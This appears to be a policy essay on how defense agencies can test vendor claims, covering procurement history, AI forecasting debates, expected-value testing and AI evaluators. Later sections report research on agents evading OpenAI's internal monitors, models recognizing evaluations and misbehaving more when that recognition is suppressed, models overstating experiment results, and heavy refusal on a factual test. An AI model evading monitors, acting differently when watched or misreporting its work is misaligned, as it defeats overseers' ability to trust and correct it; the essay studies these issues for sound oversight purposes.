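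SpaceX's competitors also doubted its plan to land and reuse rockets. The Space Review's *Reusability and other issues facing the launch industry* (2014) quotes Phil Slack, whose company sold launches on Russia's Proton rocket, as saying that nobody but SpaceX would look at reuse for the next ten years. The head of the European company Arianespace said it was studying reuse but did not consider it a major priority. These rivals had a commercial interest too, since their own rockets were not reusable. Slack's prediction held up fairly well for SpaceX's competitors. Europe's Ariane 6, which first flew in July 2024, still discards its first stage. SpaceX launched more than 130 rockets that year, nearly all with used boosters.

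However, SpaceX was wrong about the timing. In March 2014, its president, Gwynne Shotwell, hoped to return a first stage to the launch site that year and fly one again in 2015.

| SpaceX's plan | Result |
|---|---|
| Return a first stage to the launch site in 2014 | December 2015 |
| Fly a used first stage in 2015 | March 2017 |
| Ten launches in 2014 and 15 in 2015 | Six and seven |
| First flight of the larger Falcon Heavy in 2013 | February 2018 |
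| Launch about once a week, with no date given | Reached in 2022 |

Prices have not fallen as hoped. In 2014, The Space Review's *A new price point to orbit* suggested that reuse might lower the price of a Falcon 9 flight from $56.5 million to between $5 million and $7 million. In 2024, the list price was nearly $70 million. Reuse may have greatly reduced SpaceX's costs, but with little competition the company has had no need to pass on the savings. A customer in 2014 would have been right to believe that SpaceX would reuse its rockets, but a year or two later than it said, and to ignore the promised price.

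### How officials received claims about AI

The evidence that Washington ignored AI companies because it distrusted them is mixed. An October 2024 essay in Time argued that policymakers had mostly dismissed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental task a person can, as marketing hype or a metaphor. The essay called for regulation, so its author had a reason to portray officials as complacent. It also described two senators who were not complacent. At a hearing in September 2024, Josh Hawley said witnesses who had left AI companies had less of a vested interest than the companies' executives. Richard Blumenthal noted that the latest predictions put AI as smart as people one to three years away, and he also advised against trusting big technology companies. A year later, the two senators introduced a bill that would require developers to submit their most advanced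 models for government testing.

The White House accepted that AI would be powerful but paid less attention to warnings. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. That spring, an interviewer asked him whether the government could step in to stop an out-of-control AI. Vance said "I don't know," according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, and explained that China might not pause if the United States did. In June 2026, two months after Anthropic's warning about Mythos, the administration set up its voluntary system for vetting new models. A model could already take over a weakly defended network by then, so the vetting was late by that standard. But Vance's stated reason for hesitating was competition with China, so disbelief in the companies was at most one cause of the delay.

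President Trump's tone changed more abruptly. On September 14, 2026, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax," according to the Associated Press. On October 4, the Washington Examiner reported, he announced the Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The timing does not show what changed, or even that Trump had come to believe the warnings, since he could have created the task force to beat China. In November, Reuters reported that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind, and Bloomberg reported that he opposed "any form of robust regulation."

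### What the skeptics got right and wrong

*AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024), published by the law and security website Lawfare, made one of the most detailed skeptical arguments addressed to security officials. It answered Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who had predicted AGI by 2027 and was raising money for an investment fund based on that idea. Kannegieter mentioned the financial motive but relied mainly on technical evidence. The article argued that language models could not reason because they matched patterns in their training data instead of learning rules. As evidence, it cited their failures at arithmetic with five-digit numbers and a best score of 43 percent on ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles on which the average person scored 84 percent. It also argued that breaking a problem into steps would not help, because a model would still need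 common sense to choose the right steps.

Six weeks after Kannegieter made this argument, OpenAI released its first model trained to reason step by step. In December 2024, its successor, o3, scored 76 percent on ARC, and 88 percent when OpenAI let it use far more computing power. The proofs of 2026 make it hard to claim that such models cannot solve problems absent from their training data. Kannegieter had also cited a remark by OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, that the company's internal models were not far ahead of its public ones, but an executive's modest statement deserves as much scrutiny as a boast.

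Kannegieter's argument about reliability has held up better. AI that does research has to be right nearly all the time, because a single fabrication can spoil all the later work that builds on it. In late 2026, models still overstated the results of their experiments, and OpenAI's agents finished only about a third of day-long research tasks without help. Kannegieter also argued that much expert knowledge has never been written down, so models cannot learn it from text. That may be one reason AI has advanced fastest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. It is not yet known whether AGI will arrive by 2027.

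Lindsay (2025) went further in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, an essay for Perry World House, a foreign policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. The essay put the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at "approximately zero." AGI here meant a single system that exceeds people at every kind of thinking, and Lindsay expected AI to keep beating people at specific tasks. Lindsay doubted AGI on philosophical grounds, arguing that a computer has nothing at stake and cannot commit itself to anything, so people must still supply the goals and values that guide decisions in war. Like the AI Now Institute, Lindsay argued that warnings about AI help to sell it, and added that defense contractors and military purchasing offices benefit too.

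Nothing since has refuted the point about judgment. A model can break into a network without deciding whether a country should attack it. But a security agency still has to worry about machines without judgment, because an attacker can supply the goal. Lindsay was less persuasive in calling language models "bullshit machines" that produce plausible text with no concern for the truth. Their output can still be useful if something else checks it, as Lean does for proofs and a working attack does for a software flaw.

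Both writers also warned about what officials might do if they believed too much. Kannegieter feared that leaders who thought the next three years would decide the world's future could justify almost anything, and cited the coups and wars the United States supported during the Cold War. Lindsay worried about generals who start a war because they expect AI to win it quickly. O'Shaughnessy (2023) had made a similar case about domestic policy in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, arguing that licenses for training advanced models would hurt small companies and that talk of superintelligence distracted from problems such as privacy and bias. O'Shaughnessy also credited the AI discoveries of the time to the ingenuity of the scientists who framed the problems. That description fits the proofs of 2026 less well, but the harm done by a bad policy does not depend on how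 capable AI becomes.

### When is a claim worth testing?

Officials can act without settling these arguments. A claim is worth testing when its probability, multiplied by the loss from missing it, exceeds the cost of the test. Suppose a company says it has a method that could break into an agency's networks, and the agency thinks there is a 5 percent chance that this is true. If it is true and the agency does nothing, the damage will be $10 billion. The expected loss is $500 million, so a $20 million test is worth running. It would be worth running at any probability above 0.2 percent.

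This assumes that the test is accurate and that the agency can prevent the damage if warned in time. If the test caught only 80 percent of real threats and a warning prevented only half of the damage, the test would still save $200 million on average, ten times its cost.

The same 5 percent does not justify buying the company's product. Suppose a $1 billion defense prevents all the damage if the threat is real but is useless otherwise. Suppose also that the test is right 95 percent of the time, whether or not the threat is real.

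| What the agency does | Average cost, including damage |
|---|---|
| Ignores the claim | $500 million |
| Buys the defense without testing | $1,000 million |
| Tests, and buys only if the test confirms the threat | $140 million |

The $140 million consists of $20 million for the test, $95 million for the defense (which the agency buys 9.5 percent of the time) and $25 million for real threats that the test misses. A positive test raises the probability of a real threat from 5 percent to 50 percent, which justifies spending $1 billion to prevent $10 billion in damage. Before the test, the agency would most likely have bought a useless defense.

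Lindsay's essay was about AGI, meaning machines that surpass people at everything, and few claims that reach a security agency depend on AGI. The essay's "approximately zero" would rule out even the test if it applied to this claim. Testing whether a model can break into a network costs the same whatever anyone thinks about AGI.

The rule is easy to abuse, because a seller can always name a larger loss. If someone warns of $100 trillion in damage, even a one-in-a-million chance that they are right makes the expected loss $100 million, five times the cost of the test. No official can tell a chance of one in a million from one in a billion, yet that difference decides whether the test is worthwhile. Testing a thousand such claims would cost $20 billion.

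The estimate of the loss also comes from an interested party, so the agency should make its own, as the Pentagon's cost group did with the Army's costs. It should usually give larger claimed losses a lower starting probability, because $100 trillion disasters are much rarer than $10 billion ones. If its testing budget is fixed, it can then test the claims with the highest expected benefit per dollar, so a seller who inflates a number still has to compete with other claims for that budget.

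Agencies can also make sellers bear part of the cost. The Signal Corps made bidders pay for their own trials and submit a check for 10 percent of their price. The check did little to discourage Scott, whose price was so low that he had to put up only $100. A large flat deposit would have kept him out, but it might also have kept out an honest inventor with no money.

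## What can a security agency do besides discount?

The Army's 1908 contract with the Wright brothers worked because payment depended on flights rather than the brothers' claims. Agencies have other ways to get evidence instead of guessing whether a seller is honest, and Congress wrote several of them into law after the problems with FCS. All of them can fail, usually because the seller controls what the agency can see or because nobody at the agency understands the technology.

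### Separating advisers from sellers

An agency can refuse to take advice from a company that stands to profit from it. The 2006 law on lead systems integrators bars them from having a financial interest in the systems they integrate, with two exceptions. An integrator may build one of those systems if the Secretary of Defense certifies to Congress that the integrator won the work in a competition and that the Pentagon guarded against conflicts of interest. It may also work as a lower-tier subcontractor if it had no control over the process that selected it.

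The 2008 law stopped new companies from becoming integrators and restricted the existing ones. According to the text in Counsel Stack's *Contracts*, a page in a legal database, a company already in the role can get a new contract for it while the system is in development or early, low-rate production. After that, the Pentagon can award one only if it explains in writing why it cannot manage without the company and sends Congress a plan for phasing it out. The law also orders the Pentagon to build up its own workforce so that it can eventually stop using integrators.

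Both laws are still in force. In February 2026, the Pentagon rewrote its rules on contractors under an executive order meant to remove everything not required by statute or essential to sound buying. The new version, the Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 9* (2026), keeps the limits on integrators and a rule from the 2009 acquisition reform law that bars a company from advising on the engineering of a major weapon and then helping to build it. Contracting officers must scrutinize subcontracts that a prime contractor gives its own affiliate, particularly for software integration.

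The bar on advisers exempts a company whose expertise the Pentagon needs, if officials decide that its advice will still be unbiased. But an agency that needs a company's expertise that badly is poorly equipped to judge whether the advice is biased.

Golden Dome, the planned shield against missile attacks on the United States, shows how the roles can blur even when no company is the lead integrator. In March 2026, its director, General Michael Guetlein, said that the Pentagon was the lead integrator and owned the technical baseline, the approved description of the design. But nine companies are building the network that will connect the shield's sensors and weapons. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Industry Consortium Conducts Live C2 Demonstration for Golden Dome* reports that they decide among themselves what to build, when, how and which of them will do it. They brief Guetlein every week.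 They can vote out a member that falls behind, though his chief engineer makes the final decision.

Each company builds under its own contract, so the legal limits on integrators probably do not apply to any of them. Whether the government really is the integrator depends on whether Guetlein's engineers could reject the group's design and defend a different one.

### Independent cost estimates

The Pentagon's estimate for Golden Dome had reached $185 billion by March. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, estimated the cost at $250 billion to $2.4 trillion, depending on the design. Guetlein said that outside estimates rest on wrong assumptions about what the Pentagon is building. He may be right, but the Pentagon has not published its plans. According to the Progressive Policy Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly in the NDAA* (2025), Congress has demanded a report on the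 program's scope, cost and schedule, and is withholding some of the Pentagon's money until it receives a study of space-based missile defense by the Institute for Defense Analyses.

Congress had already strengthened independent estimating in the Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act of 2009, three years after the Army kept its own figure for FCS. The law created the Office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation, which took over the work of the Pentagon cost group and estimates the cost of major weapons before the Pentagon commits to them. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Effectiveness of the Office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation* (2023) credits the law and better estimates with a large improvement:

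| Measure | Before the 2009 law | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Median cost growth of major programs from the start of full development | 27% | 3% |
| Programs per year whose costs grew enough to require a report to Congress | 6.25 | 2.27 |
| Median gap between the independent estimate and the military service's own | 6.9% | 2.1% |

The office was evaluating its own work, and the newer programs had generally had less time to run over budget. The gap could have narrowed because the services became more realistic, which would be good news, or because the independent analysts became as optimistic as the services. The lower cost growth favors the first explanation. Still, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2024 NDAA* (2024), GAO found in 2023 that 14 of 35 major programs accounted for $50 billion in projected cost increases.

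The law helped in other ways too. Before development began on the Ground Combat Vehicle, the Army's attempt to replace the FCS vehicles, an independent team questioned its many requirements and seven-year schedule, according to GAO. The Army then cut the requirements. But the cost office can only advise. It also never reached its planned staff of 210 civilians, and had 120 in 2020. In 2023, the House of Representatives voted to abolish it after members complained that it was not open enough with Congress, but the final law kept it.

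Independent estimators also need records of similar projects, and they have few for an AI system whose maker has never sold anything like it.

### Paying for demonstrated results

The FCS contract paid for best efforts, and the integrator could have earned most of its fee by the 2011 design review. GAO pointed out that most cost growth in weapon programs comes after the design review, so the Army would have had little of the fee left to withhold when costs were most likely to grow.

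The Pentagon is having twelve companies pay for their own prototypes of Golden Dome's space-based interceptors, weapons in orbit that would destroy missiles in flight, and compete for prizes at four stages. According to Breaking Defense's *Space-based interceptor contractors passed first Golden Dome milestone* (2026), the companies must first complete a design and test its components, then build a prototype that can go into space, show that it works there, and show that it works with the rest of Golden Dome. The Pentagon will wait until then to decide whether the interceptors are affordable enough to produce.

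By August, all 12 appeared to have passed the first stage. They may all be good, but a test that everybody passes does not help the Pentagon choose among them. The Pentagon should learn more from the later stages.

Small prizes may also deter good companies. In *DoD envisions prize competition for boost-phase SBI prototypes* (Breaking Defense, 2025), Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute said that competing would probably cost companies many times what they could win. Those that enter anyway may be the richest or the most optimistic, and the government most needs to check the judgment of the optimists.

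A prize also pays only for what its rules describe. Netflix paid $1 million for a better way to recommend films but never used the winning method, because the gains did not justify the cost. Google's $20 million prize for a private Moon landing expired unclaimed. CSIS's *Can Prize Competitions Deliver Golden Dome's Space-Based Interceptors?* gives both examples and favors the approach NASA took in 2006, when it offered companies a total of about $800 million to develop spacecraft that could supply the International Space Station. NASA paid companies as they met agreed milestones, then bought deliveries at fixed prices. SpaceX developed the Falcon 9 under this program. Another company, Rocketplane Kistler, failed to raise the private money it had promised, and NASA ended the agreement after paying $32 million of a possible $207 million.

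An agency buying AI could pay for each software flaw that its own engineers confirm, rather than for each one reported. In curl's case, that contract wording would have reduced the number of vulnerabilities paid for from 45 to five.

### Using rivals

Vendors will look for flaws in each other's products for free if the agency lets them, for example by giving each bidder the others' test results and asking what is missing. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic did something similar by testing each other's public models, and each found a weakness that the other had little reason to advertise. OpenAI reported that Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions on one test of factual accuracy. Anthropic reported that two of OpenAI's models were more willing than its own to help with harmful requests.

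The nine Golden Dome companies also watch each other, and Guetlein credits peer pressure with keeping them on schedule. But all nine want the program to continue. They include Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Raytheon, which make or are developing the country's main ground- and sea-based interceptors. Without a share in Golden Dome, these three might have argued for those interceptors instead, much as the tank makers might have opposed FCS without a share in it. An agency that wants to hear the case against a whole program has to keep some qualified people out of the program or pay someone to make that case.

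### Scoring forecasts

An agency that records each vendor's predictions and compares them with what happened can learn how far to trust the next one. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. A forecaster gives each event a probability *p*, and the score is the average of (1 − *p*)² for the events that happen and *p*² for those that do not, so lower is better.

Suppose a vendor gives each of ten milestones a 90 percent chance and reaches six. The squared error is 0.01 for each success and 0.81 for each failure, for an average of 0.33. Someone who knew nothing and said 50 percent every time would have done better, with an average of 0.25.

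Forecasters get the best expected Brier score by announcing the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q* but announces *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest, and therefore best, when *p* equals *q*. But a vendor that can win a contract by saying 90 percent will not care about the score unless the agency uses it to choose the next contractor.

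Scores also reveal little until a vendor has made many forecasts. A vendor that reached six of ten forecast milestones might have a long-run success rate anywhere from about 30 to 85 percent. A vendor can also improve its score by predicting only easy things, so the agency should choose the questions.

It should include early milestones, because a distant delivery date can look safe for years. GAO's 2026 review of 104 weapon programs, quoted in Army Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026), found programs that were delaying important interim steps without changing their delivery dates. (The headline is wrong. Twelve years is roughly the average time that programs take to deliver, not the average delay.)

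### Statements that can lead to a lawsuit

Officials can also ask a company to repeat its claim in a document that exposes it to penalties. The prospectus for an initial public offering is one of the best, because investors can sue over an important false statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The 1995 law that protects many forecasts by listed companies does not cover these offerings.

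The threat of a lawsuit also makes the warnings in a prospectus weaker evidence. A company is much more likely to be sued for leaving out a danger than for exaggerating one, so its lawyers list every risk they can think of. An official should give more weight to a prospectus's performance figures than to its warnings.

California's SB 53 forbids large AI developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company worth over a trillion dollars.

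Federal contracts allow larger penalties. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly or recklessly deceives the government to get paid can owe three times the government's loss. Another law requires contractors to certify that the cost data behind certain negotiated prices are accurate, and lets the government reduce the price if the data are inaccurate. FCS began under an "other transaction agreement," a type of contract outside the usual procurement rules. According to GAO, a Senate committee pressed for the changes that applied more of those rules to FCS, including the one on cost data.

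Flexible contracts are popular again. CSIS recommends one for the space-based interceptors, and the 2026 defense law raised the threshold for certified cost data, according to the legal commentary site LexBlog. Both changes can attract companies that dislike paperwork, but they also make it less risky for companies to be careless with the truth. An agency that uses a flexible contract can restore some of the protection by adding its own certification requirement.

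### Who tests AI models?

Most agencies cannot test a frontier model thoroughly, so they depend on a few specialist organizations.

| | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US) | AI Security Institute (UK) | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | Part of the Commerce Department | Part of the science and technology department | A nonprofit |
| Who pays | US taxpayers | UK taxpayers | Donors, while companies supply free access to models |
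| How it gets unreleased models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | By arrangement with each company |
| What it publishes | Selected results | Selected results, without details that could help attackers | Its own reports, within confidentiality agreements |

The American center began as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in 2025. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024, while the British institute started with £100 million. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the center test major models before and after release.

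The center needs no permission to test models that anyone can download. In 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models were behind American ones in performance and security. The report may well have been right, but the center's official mission includes protecting American companies from burdensome foreign regulation. A government evaluator can have an interest in the result too, so readers should check its methods as they would a company's.

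METR does not accept payment from companies for evaluations, but it still depends on their cooperation. When it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI gave it confidential information about the model's training, and in return OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the report. METR disclosed this arrangement. Some of its conclusions also depended on the truth of OpenAI's written assurances, which METR could not check.

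Evaluators who test a model from outside generally cannot see the training data, models that a company uses only internally, or what its agents do inside the company. Deeper access can reveal much more. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes how two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system that watches OpenAI's own AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to evade it. They also learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the work began, which no test of the released product would have revealed. OpenAI now monitors the runs of its most capable models.

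### Models that recognize tests

Even an evaluator with full access faces a newer problem, because models can often tell when they are being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models a mix of transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83 percent of the time. For the people in the study, the figure was 92 percent.

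Models have improved since. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. (An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its makers intend.)

A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave normally, but there is evidence that suspicion can change the result. In 2025, when Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with recognizing tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved more often in some tests.

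The distortion could be large. Suppose a model misuses passwords in 10 percent of real tasks but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects 96 percent of tests, evaluators will see misuse in only 0.4 percent of them, one twenty-fifth of the real rate. Finding no misuse in testing would then be weak evidence that the model behaves well in real tasks.

Tests of ability are less distorted when a model suspects it is being tested. A model that breaks into a simulated network has shown that it can, whatever it believed about the network. If it fails, it may have been unable to break in or it may have held back. An agency can rely on success in a capability test, but should be more careful with failures and with good behavior. The agency can also copy its own real tasks into the tests, or monitor a random sample of what the model does after deployment.

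### What a company's own precautions reveal

A company's conduct is evidence for its claim if the company would be unlikely to act that way unless the claim were true. After finding weaknesses in current cryptography, Anthropic and OpenAI moved up their own switch to newer standards. If an official thought the weaknesses were equally likely to be serious or minor, and that the companies would move up the switch in 80 percent of serious cases and 20 percent of minor ones, then learning that they had done so would raise the official's probability that the weaknesses are serious from 50 to 80 percent.

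That may be somewhat generous. Both companies were going to switch eventually, so their only sacrifice was having to rush, and they gained a reputation for responsibility. But they could check the mathematics themselves, which gives their belief more weight.

Spending on data centers is weaker evidence about what AI will do in 2030. It shows that executives or their investors expect demand, but they can't yet check whether they are right. In the 1990s, the backers of the satellite phone company Iridium spent about $5 billion on a network that worked. The company filed for bankruptcy in 1999, nine months after starting service, because too few people wanted the phones. The Army also believed in FCS when it spent $14 billion on it.

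The precautions a company has not taken can also be informative. OpenAI has warned about losing control of AI, yet it was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs in the summer of 2026. This might reflect haste more than disbelief in the risk, but an official who hears such a warning can reasonably ask how the company has changed its own practices because of it.

### One claim, step by step

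Suppose a vendor approaches a defense agency that runs the software for moving military supplies. The vendor says its AI model finds 90 percent of serious security flaws, and that within a year the model will repair them without human help and save the agency $30 million a year. It also says adversaries already have something similar. It wants $25 million a year for the full service, or $5 million for finding flaws only.

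The agency first separates the claims in the pitch. The claim about finding flaws concerns capability, which the agency can test now. The claim about unaided repair is a forecast, the claim about savings concerns cost, and the remark about adversaries is a claim about danger.

Next the agency asks what the vendor would say if the capability claim were false. Suppose for simplicity that the model is either good, and finds three-quarters of serious flaws, or mediocre, and finds half. The agency's experience with similar products suggests a 25 percent chance that the model is good. Vendors of good models make claims like this 90 percent of the time, and vendors of mediocre ones 60 percent. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the claim raises the chance that the model is good to 33 percent.

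A 33 percent chance that the model is good is too low to justify buying it. The agency expects a good model to prevent $10 million in damage a year and a mediocre one to add nothing to its present tools. The expected saving is therefore $3.3 million, less than the $5 million price.

The agency then looks for the cheapest check that does not rely on the vendor. Its engineers have a private list of 40 serious flaws they found in old versions of the software. They run the model on those versions, using computers with no outside connection, at a cost of $300,000. To pass, the model must find at least 26 of the flaws. A good model would pass about 95 percent of the time and a mediocre one about 4 percent.

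The model finds 30. The chance that it is good rises to 92 percent, and its expected value to $9.2 million a year, so the agency should buy the $5 million service. The vendor still exaggerated, because a model that found 90 percent of such flaws would do this badly only about once in 200 tests. If the agency had rejected the model for missing the advertised figure, it would have lost a useful tool. The engineers also count the false alarms, because the agency pays for the time spent sorting through them.

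The agency checks the vendor's forecast and promised savings against the vendor's record. The developments in the vendor's last three forecasts took 1.5, 2 and 2 times as long as predicted, so the agency plans for unaided repair in about two years instead of one. Two earlier customers received 40 and 50 percent of their promised savings, which suggests savings of $12 million to $15 million a year here. Three forecasts and two customers are little evidence, but the full service would have to deliver more than 80 percent of the promised savings to cover its price by savings alone.

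| Claim | Check | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds 90% of serious flaws | 40 private flaws | About 75% | Buy for $5 million a year, with a refund if later tests fail |
| Repairs them unaided within a year | Past forecasts | About two years | Pay nothing now, and test every six months |
| Saves $30 million a year | Earlier customers | $12 million to $15 million | Do not buy the full service |
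| Adversaries have something similar | Intelligence agencies | Unknown to the vendor | Ask them, and repair the known flaws meanwhile |

The test was a good investment even before anyone knew the result. The agency would have bought nothing without it, and by running it could expect to gain about $1.45 million in the first year, nearly five times the test's cost. The figures for how often vendors exaggerate are guesses, but the decision barely depends on them. Even if the pitch had provided no evidence, the test would have raised the chance that the model was good from 25 percent to 89 percent.

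### People who can do the checking

The agency in this example could run its test only because its engineers had already found 40 flaws and could judge the model's reports. The Army had no equivalent expertise for its network in 2003. According to Grasso, the Pentagon cut its acquisition workforce by more than half between 1994 and 2005, as it turned to integrators. The shortage persists, and in July 2026 MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported GAO's finding that a lack of workers and immature technology were slowing the Pentagon's rapid purchasing programs.

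Every method here requires the agency to have its own experts. Someone has to notice that a consortium's design is poor, choose a meaningful milestone or see what a vendor's test left out. A rule against conflicts of interest can even hurt an agency without such experts, because it excludes the biased expert when the agency has no one to take their place.

Agencies can share specialists or borrow them from research centers such as the Institute for Defense Analyses, but they have to start early. In April 2007, the Coast Guard announced that it would take over management of Deepwater, its troubled program for new ships and aircraft, from a joint venture of Northrop Grumman and Lockheed Martin. Two months later, an inspector general told Congress that the service would need at least two to three years to build the expertise. The AI models that an agency set out to evaluate would be obsolete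 by then, so it needs a standing team that has already tested previous models when a vendor offers a new one.
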